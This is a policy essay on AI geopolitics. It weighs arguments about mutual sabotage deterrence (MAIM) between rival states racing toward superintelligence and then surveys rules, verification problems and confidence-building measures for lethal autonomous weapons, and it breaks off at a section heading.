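In a 2025 post, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could get so far ahead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, instead expects many small steps, with progress uneven across fields. Even a brilliant discovery has to be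 validated, and the product has to be manufactured. Mazarr concludes that no single moment will let one country impose its will on the rest.

AI research has moved towards the scenario that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that the early stages of such a feedback loop are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents now have a crucial role in building AI. But a military advantage also depends on validation and manufacturing, so faster research does not answer Mazarr's point about them.

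Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also doubted that governments would recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology or to prepare to disrupt it. This is convincing about preparation, but political leaders decide whether to attack, and they would have to believe in a danger that nobody has experienced.

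### From espionage to attack

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival's AI projects are doing.
2. Covert sabotage, which secretly degrades a project so that the finished AI disappoints its developers.
3. Open cyberattacks, which visibly disrupt data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
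5. Broader hostilities, including threats to things unconnected with AI.

They expect that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. But the ladder works only if the target cannot protect itself, and they give several reasons to think it cannot. No current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. The facility would be hard to cool, harder to expand, and still vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A rival could also sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

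RAND's main reply was *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In a later essay, Mazarr repeats their argument that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem to be counting the few sites large enough to train a leading AI system, while Mazarr seems to be counting everything a country could use to rebuild. An attacker might destroy the few sites, but this would delay the project without ending it.

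Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They allow that leaders might accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They add that a race could make war over Taiwan more likely, since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

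Cyberattacks carry less risk of war, but they may not work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that even the states with the strongest cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage with them, even in wartime. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans across all kinds of intellectual work.) AI could also help developers find and fix weaknesses in their own security. If that made cyberattacks and covert sabotage useless, a state that wanted to stop its rival would have only missiles left, so better computer security could make the stand-off more dangerous.

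### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Even a credible threat might not persuade the target to stop. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and risk sabotage.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, giving up the project is worth 0, and having it stopped by sabotage is worth −10 because of the wasted money. If sabotage works half the time, racing is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45, so the government races. To deter it, the attacker would need either a success rate above 91 per cent or the means to do more than 100 in damage. This may be why the ladder ends with threats to things unconnected with AI. A threat of sabotage should work better on a government that already fears losing control of its own project, since that government has less to gain from finishing.

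Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats tied to an intelligence recursion could steer that state towards safer methods, and protecting the project would use up money that could have gone into research. If the state protected the project anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that no state would race at all costs against a response this strong. But here they defend a more modest benefit than deterrence, which is that the rival would reach its goal later or more carefully.

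### When to attack

A state that threatens sabotage has to decide what would trigger it. A trigger is harder to define for AI than for a nuclear strike, which is unmistakable, because AI improves gradually. Mazarr argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold to look for.

Hendrycks and Khoja set a threshold at a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with full autonomy. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. They add that when verbal warnings fail, a state can use mild sabotage to show a rival that it has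 gone too far.

The power grid is an awkward comparison because everyone would notice if it failed, while outsiders would need spies or inspectors to learn whether people were still involved in a recursion inside a data centre. Coding agents already do much of the work, and developers could hand over the rest so gradually that the change had no clear date. Abecassis raised the opposite worry, that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections this would take months to years.

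Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A side that expected an attack would also have reason to hurry, because it could prevent the attack by reaching superintelligence first.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that misjudgement is a danger in any race to superintelligence and that their proposals for communication and inspection would reduce it. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM. But a government that adopted MAIM as doctrine would prepare plans and tools for early sabotage and select targets, which would make it easier to act on a misjudgement.

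### Keeping the stand-off stable, and for how long

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to stop sabotage from turning into war. Governments would explain their escalation ladders to each other and build large data centres far from cities. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and improve their cyberattacks so that they had less need for missiles. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their defences against each other's missiles.

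Inspections would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. The authors suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was building a forbidden model. They call the idea speculative. If it worked, it would remove the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman identified.

Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, that mutual threats of sabotage require AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists out but insecure enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. They expect a world with such threats to slow AI down, but they rate its risk of war as high.

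Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off it is named after. Neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other would still be able to retaliate, and peace depended on this, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They use the difference to answer Wildeford and Delaney, who had argued that retaliation would be unreliable and attackers hard to identify. MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor an identifiable attacker, they say, because people running a project have a reason to halt it if they expect sabotage, whoever the saboteur may be. That works as a point about deterrence, but after an attack, a government that can't identify the attacker may retaliate against the wrong country.

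The stand-off would probably also be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect algorithms and chips to keep improving, and developers to get better at spreading training across many sites, until nobody needs a huge data centre to advance the state of the art. They conclude that sabotage can delay AI progress but is unlikely to stop it permanently. They still don't reject deterrence, because the extra time could go into safety research, and because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war. They cannot say which risk is greater. Hendrycks and Khoja also think of MAIM as lasting only some years, until states can move to a system with better verification.

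Delaney later tried to put numbers on the forecast. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case in which the United States leads and China is the one that might attack, and estimates three probabilities:

- a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence;
- if so, a 60 per cent chance that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months;
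- if that happens too, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM describes the future. The first two steps have a 42 per cent chance of both happening, which leaves a 17 per cent chance that China attacks but the United States does not back down. So for every three futures in which MAIM works, there are about two in which it leads to an unresolved confrontation. These estimates are one person's judgements, and Delaney points out that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

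### Who would attack whom

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, approach the question from the history and theory of preventive war. A later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the same approach. They consider four variables:

- what the expected shift in power would look like, including its size, its speed and how long it would last;
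- how well the various kinds of preventive action would work;
- how much those actions would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, either as war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

In Powell's model, the first and third variables also determine whether a state attacks. The second variable matters more for AI than for many earlier technologies, because a government may not know whether destroying particular buildings would stop its rival.

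Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first state's lead to last, according to passages quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, states have time to catch up and less reason to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure.

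They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is a problem for MAIM, in which the trailing states threaten the leader. A plausible explanation is that a state that already has AGI knows what its rival stands to gain, and may trust its new weapons to limit retaliation. If so, the most dangerous period could begin after MAIM has failed, when the winner starts sabotaging everyone else.

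The two approaches lead to opposite advice about data centres. Burdette and Demelash want countries to disperse and fortify them and to build spares, so that an attack would achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat large-scale fortification as a sign of hostile intent. They disagree about whether vulnerability invites attack or discourages states from seeking dominance. It probably does both, depending on whether the state is trying to dominate or only fears that its rival is.

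### Riding out the transition

RAND researchers have since developed the case for resilience into a strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

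Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would improve its intelligence, avoid falling far behind in AI, and prepare society for cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough because the two countries trust each other too little.

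Riding out the transition, which is neither regulating nor spoiling, has the advantage that it doesn't depend on guessing correctly when a rival has become dangerous. But it doesn't delay the rival, and it could still provoke a reaction. The rival might see better-protected data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance, and new defences against its weapons as a reason to build more of them.

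For autonomous weapons, much of this strategy would consist of ordinary military measures, such as drone defences, spare factories and communications that survive jamming. Governments already pay for such measures and can take them without a rival's consent. But if each side responds to better defences with larger or faster swarms, the competition that worried Altmann and Sauer will continue.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

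Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and make drones domestically to stay competitive. They do not propose sabotaging autonomous weapons programmes. MAIM would therefore leave most of the competition in autonomous weapons alone and try to stop only a leap large enough to end that competition.

Their own account of superweapons helps explain why. It lists next-generation drones among the weapons that might bring sweeping advantages without cancelling a rival's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed state that fell behind in drones would be weaker but could still prevent its own conquest, so it would have little reason to risk nuclear war over a rival's drone factories. A small state without nuclear weapons whose neighbour had large drone swarms would have a much stronger motive for sabotage, but it would usually be less able to carry it out and have more to fear from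 retaliation.

The assumption that a programme depends on a few large data centres applies least well to autonomous weapons. If a country trained its best AI at 5 sites and made drones at 300 workshops of equal size, three successful attacks would remove 60 per cent of its training capacity but 1 per cent of its drone production. Removing 60 per cent of drone production would take 180 attacks, too many to pass off as a limited warning. The workshops would also be cheaper to replace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to fail once AI progress no longer needs big data centres, and simple autonomous weapons already don't need them.

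The timing also differs, because MAIM is meant to stop a state from doing something no state has yet done, while weapons like the Harpy already attack without human approval. A threat against autonomous weapons in general would have to make governments give up equipment they own and may be using in a war, which is much harder. The threat would be more likely to work if it concerned a future step, such as fielding swarms above a certain size or sending them near nuclear forces. Even then, the threatening state would have to notice the step, and a software update is harder to detect than a data centre large and hot enough to find from outside.

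States also could not agree to leave weapons factories exposed, as Hendrycks and colleagues want them to do with data centres. An army expects its enemy to attack its factories in wartime, so it has strong reasons to hide, disperse and defend them. The shared fear of losing control is also weaker for autonomous weapons. A malfunctioning swarm could kill many people or start a war, but governments are less likely to see it as a threat to every state's survival, so the target has less reason of its own to hold back.

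The problem of misperception does carry over. A state that believes a rival's new swarm could disable its defences within months could attack even if the belief is false. In both cases, it therefore helps if states communicate clearly what would provoke a response and allow inspections that reveal only whether they are complying. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that states will break treaties that have no threat of force behind them. A threat of limited sabotage could in principle support an agreement on autonomous weapons, as it did in the repeated game, if the parties could detect violations quickly.

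Sabotage could also slow the development of autonomous weapons indirectly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, which would include better autonomous weapons. Disabling a rival's largest data centres could delay those future designs without affecting the drones already in production. It would also interrupt any civilian services run from them.

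A MAIM-like threat would probably work best against a large coordinated swarm whose software takes scarce chips, specialised engineers and long training runs to develop. But once the software works, its owner can store copies in many places and run them on cheap machines, so sabotage would have to happen during development, when outsiders know least about whether the weapon will work.

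## Rules on autonomy and the problem of checking them

Rules on autonomy can apply to a finished weapon, even one whose software already runs on thousands of machines, so they don't depend on catching it during development. But a rule has to describe the forbidden weapon precisely enough that armies know what to give up, and other states need some way to check whether they have given it up.

Governments have made more progress on describing autonomous weapons than on checking compliance with rules about them. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the CCW, agreed on a non-binding definition and non-binding elements of a possible future instrument. In November the treaty's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal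 consensus*, 2026). The United States and Russia opposed the mandate, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### What counts as human control

Most proposals start from meaningful human control, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. A person can exercise this control by approving every attack, or by deciding beforehand what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and then leaving it to work.

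Limits set before launch can give a commander much more control over what an autonomous weapon hits. Suppose a munition that hunts military trucks mistakes 1 civilian truck in 100 for a target, and the countryside has about two civilian trucks per square kilometre. If the commander confines the munition to 5 square kilometres, it will pass about 10 civilian trucks, and the chance that it mistakes at least one for a target is about 10 per cent. In an area of 100 square kilometres it will pass about 200, and the chance is about 87 per cent. Only the size of the area differs, since the software is the same and nobody approves the attack in either case. Such limits can go out of date, however, for example if a column of refugees drives into the small area after launch.

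Governments have mostly avoided the word "meaningful". The Pentagon uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the GGE's December 2025 draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the group's last session whose title includes "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Both official phrases leave a lot to whoever decides what is appropriate. Russia's delegate said in September 2026 that states should choose their own forms and methods of control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

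### What four sets of rules would limit

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 is the only one of the four already in force. The version of 25 January 2023, which Sari (2026) cites in a study of target selection, mainly regulates procedure. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more instructions. Testers must try it against an enemy who adapts.

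Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming fire. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive bans no type of weapon and sets no numerical limits on area, time or targets. The Pentagon can also rewrite it without outside approval, which is a practical concern given Hegseth's search for rules to remove.

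The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants much firmer limits. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is much like the Pentagon's, and the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* calls it a helpful starting point. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports banning the use of such weapons when their effects cannot be foreseen and limited as the law requires, and banning weapons that attack when they detect a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon of this second kind would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire these weapons.

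The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships, because other targets can change status. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has returned to civilian use. Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for limits on the area, duration and scale of these weapons' use, and for keeping them away from civilians.

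The two-tier approach would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Switzerland's delegate made this one of three tests for the Geneva text, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). How much the approach would restrict armies depends on which weapons it bans. A European proposal from 2022 would have banned only weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Few generals want such weapons, so armies would lose little by giving them up. Campaigners would ban every weapon without meaningful human control, which might include some that armies already own. Rules for the weapons that are still allowed typically limit targets, area and duration.

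The Geneva text is a compromise between these positions. Its definition, analysed in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers any combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and without its operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, told delegates shortly before they adopted the report that only a weapon's capability matters, not the purpose it was designed for. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, covers only lasers designed to blind.

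The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* contains most of the practical limits. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also make sure that a person can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission by learning as it goes. The group's 2023 report had already called for limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

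Much of the draft uses "should". In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to make the section on testing and training legally binding. The draft became weaker instead. By July it no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC complained about the change. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he feared that "should" would dilute existing law. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The remaining text was mainly about how states use these weapons, with much less about whether they may own them.

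### One loitering munition, four verdicts

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that circles until it finds a radar to attack. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 24 models of these weapons across 16 countries, and reports that their targets have spread from radars to armoured vehicles and individual people.

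A munition might have a camera, software that recognises vehicles, and two modes. In the first, it sends the operator a picture of each vehicle and waits for approval. In the second, it attacks the first vehicle that fits its instructions. The table assumes that every attack would also have to obey the ordinary laws of war.

| What the munition does | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | Two-tier approach | Geneva text |
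|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only vehicles that the operator approves | Allowed, but the second mode triggers senior review | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but it still counts as an autonomous weapon |
| Searches a small area for tanks, without approval | Allowed after review | Allowed, with limits on area and time | Regulated, or banned under the strictest versions | Allowed if its effects are foreseeable and limited |
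| Searches for any truck the enemy may be using, without approval | Allowed after review | Banned | Depends on where the ban begins | The same test, but harder to pass |
| Searches for people, without approval | Allowed after review | Banned | Depends on where the ban begins | The same test, with no specific ban |

Nobody would forbid the first mode. The sharpest disagreement is about attacks on trucks and people, which the ICRC would ban and the Pentagon would only review. The Geneva text leaves the decision to the state using the munition, which must judge whether it can foresee the effects.

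Whether the second mode counts as autonomous depends on who chose the target. In den Bosch distinguished between a particular formation that commanders have identified and a class of objects from which the machine chooses its own target. A munition programmed to look for "tanks" therefore falls under the definition. One sent against a specific tank column probably doesn't, even if its software selects which tank to hit. The Pentagon similarly classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks a specific group of targets selected by an operator.

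*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians can justify limits on how and where armies use autonomous weapons, but not a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. This is a reasonable objection to a total ban on the second mode, because a munition that hunts tanks in an empty desert may endanger no civilians. The objection is weaker against the ICRC's ban on targeting people, which is also based on the need to protect surrendering soldiers and the risk that the weapons would spread.

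All four sets of rules are better suited to protecting civilians than to slowing a race. None caps the number of weapons, and none keeps rival swarms apart, as the narrower deal that Altmann and Sauer considered would. The targets that the ICRC treats as safest for civilians are among the most dangerous to attack in a crisis. Munitions that attack only air-defence radars are unlikely to kill many civilians, but a government that saw hundreds of them approaching could reasonably conclude that a larger attack was about to follow.

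The likely delay is modest as well, since a government that already tests and reviews its weapons would lose almost nothing.

### Why a violation is hard to see

The difference between remotely controlled and autonomous modes may be a few lines of code. As Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, outsiders may be able to see a weapon's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them. A remotely controlled munition that helps its operator follow a target may already carry the camera and processor that the autonomous version needs. Russia's Lancet, for example, tracks targets with a small computing module made by the American company Nvidia, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues.

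Even after a weapon has been used in combat, it may be hard to tell whether it broke a rule against unapproved attacks. If a munition hits a target after jamming has cut its radio link, it might have chosen the target itself, or it might have followed a vehicle that its operator had approved a few seconds earlier. Only the first would break the rule, but the wreckage may look the same in both cases. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes of loitering munitions in operations.

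A software update can also remove human control from a weapon that complied with the rules when it left the factory. If an army can secretly install the forbidden software and leave it switched off until a war, its rival may not discover the violation before the first attack, which is too late for the restraint described in the repeated game.

### Looking inside the weapon

Inspectors could examine the software directly. If 5 per cent of a large stock of munitions carried forbidden code, a random check of 50 would have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But the check would show only what was installed on the day of the visit. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspection a weak option unless states can solve the problem of updates after the inspectors leave. Inspection is also subject to the transparency-security trade-off.

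Lamberth and Scharre suggest two ways to deal with software updates. Devices on the weapons could continuously monitor the software and report any change, but they warn that a harmless improvement just before a conflict could trigger an alert and convince other states that the army was cheating. Alternatively, manufacturers could build the permitted code into the hardware, such as in memory that cannot be rewritten. Armies would strongly object to this in wartime because it would make it harder to fix errors or adapt to new kinds of jamming, and they could still get around the limits by replacing the chip. Future techniques might let inspectors confirm how software behaves without seeing secret code, but Lamberth and Scharre present this only as a possibility.

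*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains why the experience of verifying nuclear arms control doesn't transfer easily to AI. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and trained experts on both sides could check such a measurement against an objective standard. The paper finds no equivalent for AI, because researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

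Some rules on autonomy are harder to verify than others. To verify that a munition will behave predictably, inspectors would have to understand its neural network, or at least test it very widely. Checking that it needs approval before attacking might only require finding the point in its ordinary control software where it waits for a command, which engineers know how to do. Inspectors would still need proof that the code they read is the code the munition runs, and that the approval comes from a person rather than another machine.

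Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in developing the missing tools, together with arms control specialists. Their definition of arms control is broad enough to include MAIM.

### Limits that outsiders can see

If the software is hard to check, a rule could restrict something more visible. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of small drones that hunt people. A ban on only the autonomous ones would be difficult to verify, so states could ban all small armed drones, however they choose their targets. Inspectors could enforce much of this rule by measuring the drones. But armies would have to give up remotely controlled drones, which many of them now depend on, to prevent a problem with autonomous ones.

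Physical features may work better for limits on area and duration. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour can travel about 17 kilometres on a 10-minute battery and 200 kilometres on a two-hour battery. A cap on endurance would restrict how far it could search, whatever its software, although the army might be able to fit a bigger battery later.

Rules could also cover behaviour. States might agree on how an uncrewed ship should act near other vessels, and they could check compliance without knowing which algorithm controls the ship. Lamberth and Scharre admit that an update could quickly change the behaviour, and that the method fails where outsiders can't observe it, as with AI in nuclear command systems.

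States could also control the computing hardware. Large AI systems need thousands of specialised chips for training, and only a few countries control key stages of chip production. Lamberth and Scharre consider this a particularly promising way to restrict the most advanced AI, because even controls that let some chips through could stop a buyer from collecting enough. But running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one, and more efficient algorithms reduce the amount needed for training. From 2012 to 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months, a rate that cuts the requirement to a sixteenth in three years.

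Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more pessimistic. They call restrictions on AI hardware and software futile for stopping the spread of autonomous weapons, and they also fear the damage to civilian research. They are probably right about a munition that recognises trucks with a small commercial chip. Lamberth and Scharre's argument is stronger for a swarm whose software requires enormous training runs, but only until someone copies the finished software.

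### Proving that a person approved the attack

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking compliance after attacks rather than searching for forbidden weapons. Each state would have to keep evidence that a person had controlled each of its attacks, so that it could answer an accusation.

The weapon and its control station would record what the operator saw and ordered, and when. A computer would then calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the recording. The state would keep the recording secret but deposit the code with an international body. If someone later alleged that a munition had attacked without approval, the body could request the recording, recalculate the code and check whether it matched the deposited one. A state couldn't convincingly fabricate an operator's approval after the accusation, and it would reveal details only of disputed attacks.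 This reduces the security risk of inspection, but the recording might still show an enemy how the weapon finds its targets.

The system has other gaps. A matching code proves that nobody has changed the recording since the code was deposited, but the recording may have been false from the start. A state could leave some munitions outside the system and deny that they were its own. It could also refuse to hand over recordings during a war, when most disputed attacks would take place. And because the recordings cover only past attacks, they cannot show whether a state is preparing to remove its operators. Secured records are therefore more useful for enforcing a rule on use than for warning of a breakout.

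They would be most convincing for occasional attacks by expensive weapons. An army that uses thousands of cheap munitions a day would have to store and transmit far more data. Jamming might also prevent the control station from recording the final seconds of an attack, the part an investigator would want to see.

### Reducing the risk without a limit

Confidence-building measures are meant to prevent misunderstandings and accidents without banning a weapon. The best-known proposal is an autonomous incidents agreement, which Horowitz and Scharre set out in 2021 and Lamberth and Scharre also recommend. It is inspired by the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for close encounters between their ships and aircraft, banned simulated attacks, and met regularly to discuss incidents.

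An agreement on autonomous vessels could specify how they should manoeuvre near other ships and signal before using force. If a drone boat came too close, the captain of a nearby ship could compare its behaviour with the agreed rules before deciding whether it was attacking. Both navies would benefit even if they distrusted each other, and neither would have to reveal its code. However, the rules would also make the vessels predictable, and a captain who knows exactly when an uncrewed vessel will turn away can drive it out of disputed waters without firing. The agreement would also do little on land, where forces at war have no safe distance to keep, and it would not delay the arrival of new weapons.

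To increase transparency, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that governments agree on levels of autonomy, decide which levels are acceptable in which circumstances, and publish detailed reports on what their autonomous weapons can do and where they use them. Independent observers would also work inside command centres, where they could notice things that inspecting a munition would not reveal, such as operators approving targets without looking at them. But few governments at war would let outsiders into their command centres, and the accuracy of the published reports would depend on the honesty of the ministries that write them.

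In the same paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues raise a concern that none of the four sets of rules addresses. They fear that wars will become more frequent if governments can fight them without losing many of their own soldiers, even if the machines obey the law perfectly. They would therefore require a significant human presence on the battlefield. Compliance is fairly easy to check, since soldiers are harder to fake than software. But governments would have to expose their own people to danger for the sake of restraint, which is very difficult to explain to voters.

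Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal arms control, since countries are still working out how they want to use AI for national security. They see confidence-building measures as a possible tool in the meantime. But if armies become attached to their autonomous weapons while diplomats build confidence, limits may become harder to negotiate. Lamberth and Scharre make the related point that states may find it easier to ban weapons their forces do not yet rely on.

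### Approval in name only

A rule that requires human approval may change how an attack is documented more than how it is carried out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that "human-in-the-loop" is becoming a meaningless phrase. It used to suggest hands-on remote control, but it increasingly describes a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

If one operator supervises 30 munitions and each proposes a target every five minutes, the operator has 360 decisions to make an hour, or 10 seconds for each. The operator can press a button in that time but probably can't work out whether a truck is carrying shells or vegetables. A limit of three munitions per operator would allow 100 seconds for each decision. A workable standard for approval would need to set a limit of this kind and specify what information the operator must see.

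An investigator with access to secured records could check how often operators reject proposed targets. If an operator approves every target, the operator may not be reviewing them properly, or the software may be very accurate. Armies that knew investigators checked the rejection rate could also tell operators to reject a few targets at random.

Nominal approval is particularly bad because it combines the disadvantages of both modes. The munition is still slow and vulnerable to jamming, and the operator's judgement does little to protect civilians. The operator may also be blamed for a mistake that nobody could have caught in 10 seconds.

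Definitions create other ways around the rules. SIPRI notes that the characterisation in the group's draft would not cover AI systems that only advise people on what to attack, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. An army could therefore stay outside the definition by letting software choose the targets and having a person accept each choice almost automatically. A commander might also exploit the distinction between a class of targets and a specific group by designating an entire brigade, scattered over hundreds of square kilometres, as one formation and letting the munitions find its vehicles.

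The definition may also cover too much. In the EJIL: Talk! analysis, Aurel Sari observes that the phrase "operating together" could include sensors and computers that are not weapons. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and a third machine may attack, with the roles changing from hour to hour. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In den Bosch thought the new wording meant the same, but Sari doubts it and suggests that states might have to legally review any equipment that could contribute to an attack. A government that found this impractical would be tempted to read the definition more narrowly, and other governments would then disagree about whether it was complying.

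### How quickly a state could break out

The time needed for a breakout depends on what a rule makes an army give up. Suppose an army has 20,000 remotely controlled munitions. If autonomy required new hardware, and factories could make 1,000 autonomous munitions a month, replacing the whole stock would take 20 months, and other states might notice the purchases. If the existing munitions needed only a software update, the army could convert them in days. Under a rule that limits use but allows possession, the army could keep the autonomous mode installed and order its soldiers to switch it on.

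Each side would know this about the other, so each would prudently keep autonomous software ready in case the other broke the agreement first. The race to develop that software would then continue even while both armies complied in the field. In a crisis, each side might fear that the other had already switched to autonomous software, and neither could easily show that it hadn't. A badly designed rule could therefore add to the pressure to act first that Altmann and Sauer describe.

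Even after installing the software, an army that had obeyed a rule against practising with the autonomous mode might need months or years to learn to use it well. Such a rule might delay effective use of that mode for longer than a ban on the software itself. It would also be somewhat easier to check, because satellites can detect large exercises, though they could not show whether the drones or their operators were choosing the targets.

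## What past weapons treaties and the autonomous weapons talks show

A short breakout time matters less if neither side wants to break out. Earlier treaties show when states have kept promises to give up or restrict a weapon, and more than a decade of talks shows how willing they are to make such promises about autonomous weapons.

### Why some limits have lasted

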